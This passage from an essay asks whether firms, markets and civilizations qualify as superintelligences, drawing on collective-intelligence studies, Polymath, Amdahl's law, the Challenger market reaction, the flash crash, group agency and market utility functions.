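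Even if Woolley's team is right, the collective intelligence factor can't show whether a group thinks better than its best member, because it only compares groups with one another. A group could score higher than every other group in the study on every task, and its cleverest member might still have scored higher alone. The groups also had two to six members and worked for no more than an hour or two, so the results are weak evidence about a company as large as Boeing.

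Some of the older experiments in the AI Impacts list compared groups with individuals. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups succeeded much more often. But a group of four is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the problem. If one person in seven can solve it, a group of four will include at least one solver about 46 per cent of the time, since 1 − (6/7)⁴ is 0.46. A group can therefore beat the average individual by a wide margin without beating its best member.

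Shaw's records do suggest that groups have a further advantage, because people find others' mistakes more easily than their own. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. But adding more people may soon stop helping. When Donald Taylor and William Faust tested people on a version of "twenty questions" in 1952, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

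### Mathematicians on a blog

Mathematics suits groups unusually well, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem is about noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If you fill any fixed fraction of the squares, however small, you must complete a line once the board has enough dimensions. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved it in 1991 with difficult methods from another field.

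Gowers asked people to post small ideas as they had them instead of going away to think. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, and by March he was confident that they had a proof. They published it under the name D. H. J. Polymath. The project is probably the clearest case of a group producing a proof that none of its members had when they began. The participants included some of the best mathematicians alive, and one of them might have found the proof alone, but in the comments people took up half-formed ideas and corrected them within hours.

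A later Polymath project shows the limits more clearly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before. A Polymath group led by Terence Tao then improved each part of his argument, bringing the number down to 4,680. The work suited a group well because anybody could improve a part and the rest could check it. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that brought the number down to 600. Tao independently found a similar method at about the same time. The group then used the new approach to reduce the number to 246.

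Individuals made the two large steps, and the group then developed each as far as it could. One project is a small sample, but Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found a similar pattern in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and scored each by how later work cited it. Let *i* be the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its references. The disruption score is (*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j* + *k*). It approaches 1 if people cite the paper instead of its references, and −1 if they always cite them together.

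Smaller teams produced more disruptive work, while larger teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas and were more likely to write highly cited papers. The pattern held when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists working in teams of different sizes, so it doesn't just reflect differences in who joins large teams.

The result may still reflect the kinds of projects scientists join. A scientist with a strange idea can more easily persuade two friends than a committee with money for fifty people. The length of a paper's reference list can also affect its score, because a longer list gives later papers more chances to cite both the paper and one of its references, and large teams may write longer lists. At most, the result shows that adding people to a team doesn't reliably produce more original work, and that science needs both small and large teams.

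### Ten thousand average physicists

AISafety.info makes the strongest claim about the limits of what adding more people can achieve. It says that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably fail to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because Einstein was thinking on a "qualitatively higher level".

This is a thought experiment, and Miles's model gives it less support than one might expect. The best of ten thousand independent ideas scores about 177, which is very high, but general relativity was a long series of ideas, each depending on earlier ones. If it took ten steps, and an average physicist had a 2.3 per cent chance of finding each one (equivalent to a score of 140), the chance of one physicist finding all ten alone would be about one in 27 quadrillion. The chance that any of ten thousand physicists working separately would do so is still negligible.

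If the physicists can recognize each correct step as soon as someone takes it, they can all start the next step from there. Even a hundred of them would then have about a one in three chance of finishing, and a thousand would almost certainly succeed. So the claim about Einstein depends more on whether ordinary physicists could have known partway through that they were making progress than on how clever the best idea is.

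The history suggests that they would have struggled. Einstein worked on general relativity, with interruptions, from 1907 to 1915. Max Planck, a leading physicist, reportedly advised him against it and thought that nobody would believe him even if he succeeded. Einstein couldn't always recognize a correct step either. In 1913 he published a version with the wrong equations, which he defended for two years. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a specialist, found him the geometry of curved spaces that he needed, but Einstein was the one who knew what the theory was missing.

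Yudkowsky suggests that adding more people might not make up for this, because some problems may need one large brain whose parts exchange a lot of information quickly. People can exchange only what they can put into words or symbols. If a physicist has a half-formed sense of what gravity must be like but can't write it on a blackboard, nobody else can take the next step from it. Yudkowsky thinks a machine could get around this limit by enlarging a single mind instead of adding more minds.

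A civilization can still have general relativity. It only needs one Einstein and enough other people who can use the theory and test it, as astronomers did when they measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. On problems like this, a civilization thinks about as well as its best member, although it can remember and build on what that person did.

### Strategy and testing

Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. He writes that firms are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. Miles similarly suspects that when a company outsmarts its competitors, this is usually because a few unusually clever people run it. Neither offers data, but the argument from recognition makes their view plausible. Employees may suggest excellent strategies, but the firm will adopt only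 those that its directors can recognize as excellent. Recognizing them is hard, because a merger or a new line of business may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise.

Some decisions that look like strategy are easier to test than others. A retailer can try ten layouts in ten shops and keep the one that sells most, so it can find a good layout even if every manager would have predicted the wrong winner. Boeing can compare model wings this way in a wind tunnel, but it can't try ten versions of a decision to build a new airliner and keep the most profitable.

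## How fast collectives think and react

A retailer with ten shops can try ten layouts in a month, while a retailer with one shop would need ten months. But if it takes a month to see how well a layout sells, adding shops won't give the answer in a week. Engineers call these two kinds of speed throughput, which is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and latency, which is how long one piece of work takes.

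Miles explains the difference between latency and throughput by comparing two ways of sending a large file. Over a dial-up internet line, the first bit arrives almost immediately but the rest trickles in, so latency and throughput are both low. A disk sent by post takes days to arrive but delivers the whole file at once, so both are high. He thinks companies are like the disk, because they do a vast amount of thinking but react slowly.

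### The part of the work that has to wait

Some jobs are parallel, meaning many people can work on them at once. To add up a thousand numbers, ten people can take a hundred each, and one of them can then add the ten totals. Other jobs are serial, meaning each step must wait for the one before. Miles's example is simulating a thousand seconds of some process. Nobody can work out the hundredth second without knowing what happened in the ninety-ninth, so extra people hardly help.

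Most work is a mixture, and a formula named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl gives the most that extra workers can achieve. If a share *s* of the work is serial, *N* workers can speed it up by at most

speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Suppose a job would take one person ten days, and one of those days is serial work, which can't be divided among people. Ten people would need at least 1.9 days, a hundred would need 1.09 and a thousand would need 1.009, which is about 9.9 times as fast as one person. Any group needs at least the one serial day, so it can't be more than ten times as fast as one person. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that the limit also held for small teams of AI agents, which gained almost nothing on mostly serial tasks.

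Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a group can finish a fixed job. Large firms more often take on larger jobs, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points to a second formula, by the computer scientist John Gustafson, that covers this case. Suppose a thousand people work for ten days. On one day everyone waits while one person does a serial step, and on the other nine they all work at once. One person would need 9,001 days to do the same work, so the group does about 900 times as much as one person could in ten days. Boeing uses its thousands of engineers this way, to design very complicated aircraft rather than to design simple ones faster.

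Both formulas overestimate how much real organizations gain from adding people, because they leave out the time people spend talking to one another. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents with collective rewards, adds this time to Amdahl's law. Suppose each regular contact with a colleague takes one per cent of a person's time. If everyone keeps in touch with everyone else, fifty people spend about half their time talking and do the work of 25, while a hundred spend 99 per cent of their time talking and do the work of one.

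A hierarchy avoids most of this. If the hundred people talk only to their own manager and staff, they have about two contacts each on average and do the work of 98. But people now have to wait while questions travel up the hierarchy and decisions travel down. In the ten-day job, if this waiting adds nine days or more, the organization will be slower than one person working alone, however many people it employs.

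### Slower than their own staff

*Superintelligence 5* describes someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An assistant can try to stop the thief immediately, but only as fast as a person can react. Target contributed by having someone there who knew what to do, which may have taken months or years of planning. If the thief does something the procedures don't cover, the assistant has to improvise, and the company is then no cleverer than the assistant.

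Organizations can also be much slower than their members to act on what those members know. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, recount that NASA expressed concern about the seals in the space shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets as early as 1982, and that a NASA analyst warned in July 1985 that they were a particular problem in cold weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended postponing the launch of the shuttle Challenger because of the cold. NASA launched it anyway on 28 January 1986, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died. This was a failure of judgement as much as of speed, but some individuals had recognized the danger long before their organizations acted on it.

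### Thirteen minutes

The same disaster is also the best-known evidence that a market can be very quick. The Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. New York time, and the news reached the Dow Jones newswire at 11:47. By 11:52 so many people were trying to sell Thiokol shares that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them. It didn't halt trading in the other three main contractors.

| Company | Its part in the shuttle | Early fall in share price | Fall by the end of the day |
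|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed | Ground support | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Rockwell | The shuttle itself and its main engines | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 6.0%, when trading resumed | 11.9% |

Maloney and Mulherin argue that traders had picked out Thiokol within minutes. Their evidence is that buyers for its shares disappeared while the other three companies' shares still had buyers. The early prices don't show this, since all four stocks fell about as far. By the close of trading, Thiokol's price had clearly separated from the others, so it is safer to say that the market took an afternoon. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, an earlier study of the same contractors, says only that the market identified Thiokol "within days".

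Information Transfer Economics' *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) objects that Thiokol's shares may have fallen furthest simply because the company depended most on the shuttle. Maloney and Mulherin had already considered this. NASA accounted for 18 per cent of Thiokol's sales, compared with 9 to 12 per cent for the others, and they calculate that this greater dependence would explain a fall of about 4.5 per cent, not the actual 12. Thiokol also lost about $200 million in market value that day, close to their estimate of what the accident eventually cost it.

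The answer to the objection is convincing, but this is only one event. A random pick among the four contractors would have been right a quarter of the time, and people tell this story because the market was right.

The presidential commission took more than four months to reach a conclusion, which people often contrast with the market's speed, but it had a harder question to answer. It had to find out which part had failed and why, so that engineers could fix it. Share prices could not have shown that cold had stiffened a rubber seal.

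It isn't clear how the traders knew. Maloney and Mulherin found no record of Thiokol insiders trading that day, although engineers and junior managers didn't have to report their trades. Whoever sold before the halt avoided only about $114,000 in losses. If the information did come from people who knew about the seals, the market, like the shop assistant, reacted quickly because somebody had done the thinking beforehand.

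Markets can react faster than firms. A price can move as soon as the first well-informed people trade, but a firm often can't act until everyone whose approval it needs has agreed. Even so, a market of people is only about as fast as its fastest members, because someone has to work out that a price should move before it does.

### Faster than people can follow

Computers have since taken over much of the trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 that afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

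High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began passing them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the trading volume, which allowed the program to sell faster.

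At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it had almost recovered by 3:08. In the meantime, people had traded some shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent higher or lower than minutes earlier. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), regulators released their final findings on 30 September, nearly five months later.

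Much smaller crashes happen too quickly for anyone to notice at the time. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in individual shares between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than a second and a half. An event counted only if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8 per cent in total. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realize that her king is in trouble.

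Johnson and colleagues suggest that programs have to be simple to act this quickly, and that many of them therefore adopt the same strategy and push the price the same way. If they are right, the fastest programs in the market also do the least processing. But their data didn't identify the traders, and *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about the causes.

Markets react faster than any person, but only in setting prices, and their speed comes from machines, so it is poor evidence of what people can do together. The goods and businesses being priced change far more slowly. Traders repriced Thiokol within an afternoon of the Challenger disaster, but the shuttle didn't fly again for more than two years. Users can cut back on tin within days of a price rise, but a new mine takes years to open. Most new laws and most research also take years.

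### What digital hardware would change

Bostrom expects digital minds to be much faster than this. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and optical signals between processors travel about two million times faster. The brain makes up for its slow parts by doing a great deal in parallel, and Bostrom reckons it can't do much more than a hundred steps in sequence in under a second.

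Slow signals also limit how large a single mind can be. For a signal to cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, the brain must be no more than about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and its signals could still make the round trip in that time.

By the same reasoning, a firm is only loosely integrated. Two colleagues in a room need a couple of seconds to ask and answer a question, about two hundred times longer, and by e-mail the exchange may take hours. A team of AI agents running at machine speed could avoid most of this delay.

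Bostrom's ratios compare components, and one transistor does much less than one neuron. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* therefore supposes that it takes a thousand transistor operations to match one firing of a neuron. Even then, a transistor that switches a billion times a second would be about ten thousand times faster than a neuron that fires a hundred times a second.

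Amdahl's law applies to fast minds as well as to large groups. If waiting to see how patients respond takes a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug, even infinitely fast thinking could speed up development at most tenfold. A digital mind's speed would matter most in work that is nearly all thinking, such as mathematics, programming or trading.

### Speed in the definition and in the danger

Firms, governments and scientific communities fail the speed test on problems that can't be split among people, because they can't solve them faster than a capable person and usually take longer. Civilization does worst, since nobody can give an answer on behalf of the whole. Markets pass only when the answer is a price.

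Whether slowness disqualifies collectives depends on the form of superintelligence. Bostrom's definitions of the speed and quality forms both require at least human speed, but his definition of the collective form doesn't mention speed. The omission seems reasonable. If a machine took a month over every answer but regularly solved problems that no scientist had been able to solve, most people would call it superintelligent. Slowness alone is therefore a weak reason to deny that Boeing is a superintelligence. A stronger reason is that on problems that can't be divided among people, Boeing is slower than its best engineer and probably no cleverer.

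Speed matters more to how dangerous something is. Miles thinks corporations are controllable in large part because they react slowly, so even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on how quickly machines might become superintelligent, similarly says that a transition that takes decades leaves time to pass laws and correct them, while one that takes minutes or days leaves time only for measures already in place. In the flash crash, the five-second pause worked because the exchange had foreseen that kind of crash and programmed the response in advance.

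## Whether firms and markets have goals of their own

In the flash crash, traders' combined behaviour pushed prices hard in one direction, though presumably nobody wanted that result. People who call firms and markets superintelligences often make a stronger claim, that the firm or market as a whole pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from what its members want.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit defend a version of the claim that firms have goals of their own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. He thinks that firms, courts and states literally meet this definition. He argues that social scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them, and that this gives us provisional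 grounds for thinking the beliefs and goals are real. Physicists accept electromagnetic fields for the same kind of reason, since they can't explain certain events without them. List also suggests that a profit-maximizing firm fits economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does.

Most groups fail List's test for agency, which is whether treating the group as an agent helps to explain what it does. We gain nothing by ascribing goals to the pedestrians on a street as a group, and we can explain a strike by what the individual workers want. The members of a group that passes can still disagree about almost everything. List concludes that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware.

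*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) presents the strongest objection, from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. Velasquez argues that every corporate action originates in some member, and that people have intentions because they have conscious minds, while a corporation has them only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy or because the law treats it that way. List can reply that his definition doesn't mention consciousness. But he also needs the group's goals to be indispensable for explaining what it does, and they aren't if we can explain everything a firm does by what its members want, as we perhaps can with Apple's dismissal of Jobs.

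### A board that overrules all its members

List and Pettit's best answer relies on a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three directors must decide whether to close a chemical plant.

| Director | The plant is unsafe | An unsafe plant must close | Close the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

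Each director reasons consistently. Brown thinks the plant is unsafe but the firm could run it anyway, and Clark thinks it is safe. But if the board adopts the majority's answer to each question, it holds that the plant is unsafe, that an unsafe plant must close, and that this plant should stay open.

Changing the size of the majority doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that if a voting rule treats members equally and settles every question in the same way, by looking only at the votes on that question, it can't guarantee complete and consistent answers for every combination of members' views.

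A board that wants to be coherent therefore has to give something up. If it votes on the two premises and accepts what follows, it closes the plant even though two of the three directors oppose closing it. If it votes only on closure, the plant stays open, but the board has no agreed reasons to give an inspector or to apply to its next plant. It can also take the questions one at a time and stick to its earlier answers, but then the result depends on the order. The plant stays open if the board votes on closure first and shuts if it votes on closure last.

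List mentions cases in which a group holds a view that no member shares. This can happen when a decision rests on three premises. Suppose three directors vote on whether a plant is unsafe, whether repairs are impossible, and whether an unsafe plant that cannot be repaired must close. Each director rejects a different premise, so all three oppose closing the plant. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so a board that accepts what follows from its premises must close it. Someone who asked the directors about closing the plant, without knowing how the board made decisions, would predict the wrong outcome.

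This is good evidence that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. It is weaker evidence that the group has a mind of its own, because the directors can still get their way. Under the original votes, Brown can see that accepting both premises will close the plant. If Brown votes that the plant is safe, the board rejects that premise and the plant stays open. The board keeps a separate view only if the directors care more about following the procedure honestly than about the result. Judges often do, since their careers and training depend on it, but directors with a lot of money at stake may not.

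### What firms pursue

Economists usually assume that a firm's goal is profit. But the owners of a large firm rarely run it. They hire managers, who know more about the business than the owners do and have interests of their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and managers have the same problem with the people they hire.

The gap between executives' interests and shareholders' can be large. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated in 1990 that a typical American chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. At that rate, wasting $10 million of the firm's money costs the chief executive $32,500, so an executive can still come out ahead by ordering a headquarters or corporate jet that loses the owners millions. Share options have since tied executives' wealth more closely to the share price, though still far from one for one.

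Studies of firms' behaviour suggest that they pursue profit only loosely. In 2003, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported on American states that had passed laws making hostile takeovers harder, which made bad managers less likely to lose their jobs. Wages rose, especially for white-collar staff, firms closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. The managers apparently used their freedom to make their own lives easier rather than to expand their firms. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow reported in 2019 that most American food, drugstore and general retail chains charge nearly the same prices in rich and poor neighbourhoods, and estimated that this costs the median chain $16 million a year in profit.

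Even managers who watch the accounts closely may not be maximizing profit. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives and reported in 2005 that 78 per cent would sacrifice some of the firm's long-term value to make its earnings look smooth from one quarter to the next.

Yudkowsky adds in Arbital that executives may pass up chances to make the firm money because they fear personal legal liability. He also notes that firms pursue their own survival only some of the time. Survival is useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursued any goal strongly enough would protect itself. Some companies do fight hard to stay alive, but others behave as if their executives were lazy. Employees won't do everything possible to save their company, and most look for another job when it is failing.

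Competition limits this slackness, since a firm that ignores profit for long enough will run out of money. Profit is therefore still the best guess at what a firm will pursue. List's definition of an agent doesn't require a firm to pursue profit alone, because people are agents too, and few of them have a single goal. But the argument that a superintelligence would try to control nearly everything requires it to be a strict maximizer, and a firm whose managers would give up profit for a quiet life is not one.

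### What a market adds up to

A market has no board, so any goal it has must show up in its prices and trades. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes how he came to look for the utility function of financial markets, meaning a scale that scores every outcome. Economists hold that these markets are extremely hard to exploit, and writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems", under which anyone who can't be exploited must act as if they were maximizing some utility function. Wentworth reasoned that if both ideas are right, financial markets must have a utility function.

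The economist Takashi Negishi gave one answer to whether markets have goals in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960). He proved that when prices balance supply and demand under perfect competition, the outcome maximizes a weighted sum of consumers' utilities. Each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, which is how much one more dollar would increase their utility.

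DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, gives a short derivation. Move a crumb of bread from Ann to Bob once prices have settled. If the weighted sum is already as large as possible, such a tiny move can't change it, so Ann's weight times the crumb's value to Ann must equal Bob's weight times its value to Bob. Both pay the same price for bread, and both have already spent their money as they like best, so the crumb is worth to each of them what its price in dollars is worth. The ratio of their weights must therefore be

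weight of Ann / weight of Bob = (value of a dollar to Bob) / (value of a dollar to Ann).

Suppose there are 100 loaves at $1 each, Ann has $90 and Bob has $10, and each person's satisfaction is the logarithm of the number of loaves they get. Ann buys 90 loaves and Bob buys 10. This division maximizes 0.9 times Ann's satisfaction plus 0.1 times Bob's. The weights are their shares of total income, as in the two-consumer economy of *The Economy's Potential* (2022). With equal weights, the best division would be 50 loaves each. Another loaf would add about nine times as much to Bob's satisfaction as to Ann's, but his satisfaction has only a ninth of the weight of hers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper concludes that the desires of those with the least need get the greatest weight.

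A competitive market behaves as though it were maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's utility, with more weight on richer people. This is a useful description, but it isn't much of a goal. As DeLong observes, every efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses, maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. Negishi's result identifies the weights for the market's outcome, but nobody can work them out until prices have settled, because they depend on who ends up rich. If a new machine halves Bob's wages, his weight falls, and the market now "wants" less for him. We usually explain what someone does by what they want, but here we can only work out what the market "wants" after we know the outcome.

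The theorem also relies on conditions that real markets often violate. Negishi assumed perfect competition and no economies of scale, and DeLong adds that there must be no externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a trade. If a factory's smoke makes its neighbours ill and nobody pays for the harm, the market may not maximize any weighted sum of people's welfare.

### An island that changes its mind

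A market would have a goal in a fuller sense if its total purchases always looked like the choices of one sensible consumer. Many economists model whole economies this way, as a single "representative" individual. But Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that total demand need not look like one consumer's choices, even if every consumer is perfectly rational. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties carry over from individuals to their total demand: small price changes cause only small changes in demand, the total value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and only relative prices matter. As long as no price gets too close to zero, any pattern of demand with these properties could come from some group of rational people.

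An island with two inhabitants shows what can go wrong. Ann grows 120 loaves of bread a year and always has two loaves with each bottle of wine. Bob makes 120 bottles of wine and always has two bottles with each loaf. They trade with the mainland at mainland prices.

| Prices | Ann buys | Bob buys | The island buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread $2, wine $1 | 96 loaves, 48 bottles | 30 loaves, 60 bottles | 126 loaves, 108 bottles |
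| Bread $1, wine $2 | 60 loaves, 30 bottles | 48 loaves, 96 bottles | 108 loaves, 126 bottles |

The island has $360 to spend in both cases. When bread is expensive, it could buy the basket with more wine for $342, but it pays $360 for the basket with more bread. When wine is expensive, it could buy the basket with more bread for $342, but it pays $360 for the basket with more wine. No single consumer with fixed tastes would do this. The island does it, though Ann's and Bob's tastes never change, because expensive bread makes Ann rich and expensive wine makes Bob rich.

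Total demand can also push prices away from balance. If the island stopped trading with the mainland, supply and demand would balance when a loaf and a bottle cost the same. But if bread became slightly more expensive than wine, Ann would be richer, the islanders would want more bread than they had, and the price of bread would rise further. The island's market therefore doesn't fit Flint's definition of an optimizing system, which moves back towards its target after a disturbance.

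Kirman also points out that one imaginary consumer can match everyone's total purchases, both before and after a change, without sharing their preferences. Economists might infer from this consumer's choices which situation society prefers. But in an example Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, the imaginary consumer prefers the situation before the change and every real person prefers the one after it. If we took this consumer's preferences as the market's goal, we would be giving the market a goal that everyone in it opposed.

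The theorem shows what is possible but not how often it happens. If Ann and Bob always received fixed shares of the island's income, whatever the prices, the island would behave like one consumer. Kirman thinks that differences between people may even make total demand more regular in a large economy. Still, he concludes that the representative individual "deserves a decent burial". If he is right, List's argument doesn't extend from firms to markets, because economists don't need to treat a whole economy as one agent, and doing so sometimes misleads them.

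### A committee that no one can cheat

Wentworth reached a similar conclusion about financial markets by a different route. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagined a committee that owns a pizza and changes the toppings only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever it has. Nobody can sell it a series of changes that leaves it with the original pizza and less money, because it never accepts a change that makes any member worse off.

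*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, gives an example with a third topping that shows the committee doesn't just rate the two toppings equally. Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Lorell likes anchovy better than either, and Wentworth likes it less than either, so one of them vetoes every change to or from anchovy. On a single scale, anchovy would have to score the same as both mushroom and pepperoni. Those two would then score the same as each other, but both members prefer pepperoni.

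Wentworth argued in 2019 that a market is such a committee. Traders accept deals that leave none of them worse off, but they never agree to just redistribute their wealth. Which deals the market as a whole will accept therefore depends on who holds the wealth, and prices don't show that. A market can be almost impossible to exploit without having one overall goal.

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind, and he credits Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. The committee members can do better by signing a contract. Wentworth promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell promises not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can then get from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. If one of these changes is likely to come up more often than the other, they can draw lots to decide whether each promise takes effect. On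 average, they then eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni in place of some of the mushroom. After enough contracts like this, the committee has a single consistent ranking and behaves like one agent.

Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) describes a market that is offered two trades. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so the market accepts neither. But if they took both, Alice would be two peppers up and Bob would be back where he started. Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more pepper than before.

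### Defect, safeguard or neither

Soares thinks a market that turns down such gains is failing to do what smarter participants would. Alice and Bob want more peppers, so if they are clever enough they will find a way to get them. On this view, a collective with no single goal is not yet very intelligent, and we should expect it to become more unified as its members become more capable. Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who think real markets don't behave like one agent "why aren't you rich yet?", since anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge for it.

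A reasonable reply is that Alice and Bob know what the goods are worth to each other, while real traders usually don't. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, in general no bargaining rule can guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. Each side has a reason to misstate what the good is worth to get a better price. So a market can remain disunited even if every trader is brilliant. Wentworth and Lorell also concede that their argument is harder to make when the members have different beliefs about which offers will come, and Wentworth still doubts that a system made of weak agents would choose to grow more capable in the way Soares describes.

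Others think disunity can be a safeguard. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proposed building AI systems with deliberate gaps in their preferences, so that they are willing to shut down when someone presses a button. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is a problem for this proposal, because an AI with such gaps might do better by its own standards if it filled them in. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility must pursue strategies worse than others available to them. Petersen supports him in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) by proving that an agent with gaps can avoid sure losses without filling the gaps, provided it plans ahead and never picks a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen earlier. Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay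 against water. Once the mule walks towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it had no preference for water when it set off.

Petersen's rule shows that an agent can stay disunited without being worse off, but it doesn't show that the agent will stay that way. A firm's owners want to fill the gaps in its preferences. Bonuses and share options are contracts that make managers want what the shareholders want, much as the pizza committee's promises turn two sets of tastes into one ranking. A firm that solved its principal-agent problem completely would waste less money, but it would also have fewer people who hesitate because they care about other things. Some of the features that Yudkowsky thinks make firms less dangerous than a superintelligence are therefore failures that a good management consultant would try to correct.

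A third view is that unity hardly matters, because a system can do great harm without having goals. List describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. The ferry company had terrible safety procedures, and one commentator said it had "the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Nobody intended the disaster, and a company with a firmer goal of keeping its ships afloat might have prevented it. Stross's example of a transport system that kills over a million people a year doesn't need a goal to cause those deaths either.

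Harm can be harder to stop when its source has a goal, because the source may look for ways around the law. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, programmed millions of diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and to run cleanly only during them. This went on for years until researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads and American regulators pressed the company to explain the difference from the test results.

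## Whether firms and civilizations can redesign themselves

Volkswagen couldn't reprogram its engineers the way it could reprogram its cars. An AI might be able to rewrite the program it runs on, and much of the worry about superintelligence depends on this possibility. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines the statistician I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people.

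The reading group on Bostrom's book noticed that this argument doesn't depend on the first mind being a machine. Firms and research institutes have outperformed individuals for centuries, and many spend a lot of money trying to work better. If anything above the human level can keep improving itself, it is odd that none of these organizations has taken off.

One sceptic about AI risk argued that organizations already exceed human intelligence and already try to increase it, by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. We should therefore worry more about the unfriendly organizations we have than about machines we may never build. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had objected that organizations are less versatile than people. By superhuman intelligence he meant something at least as good as humans at just about every skill they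 use to reach their goals, including proving theorems, manipulating people and composing music. An organization that is very good at digging oil wells isn't usually the best at writing novels. The sceptic replied that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count.

That reply is too broad, since a thermostat also has every skill its goal requires. But Muehlhauser's objection doesn't solve the puzzle either, because a firm can improve itself without being able to write novels, as long as it is good at improving firms.

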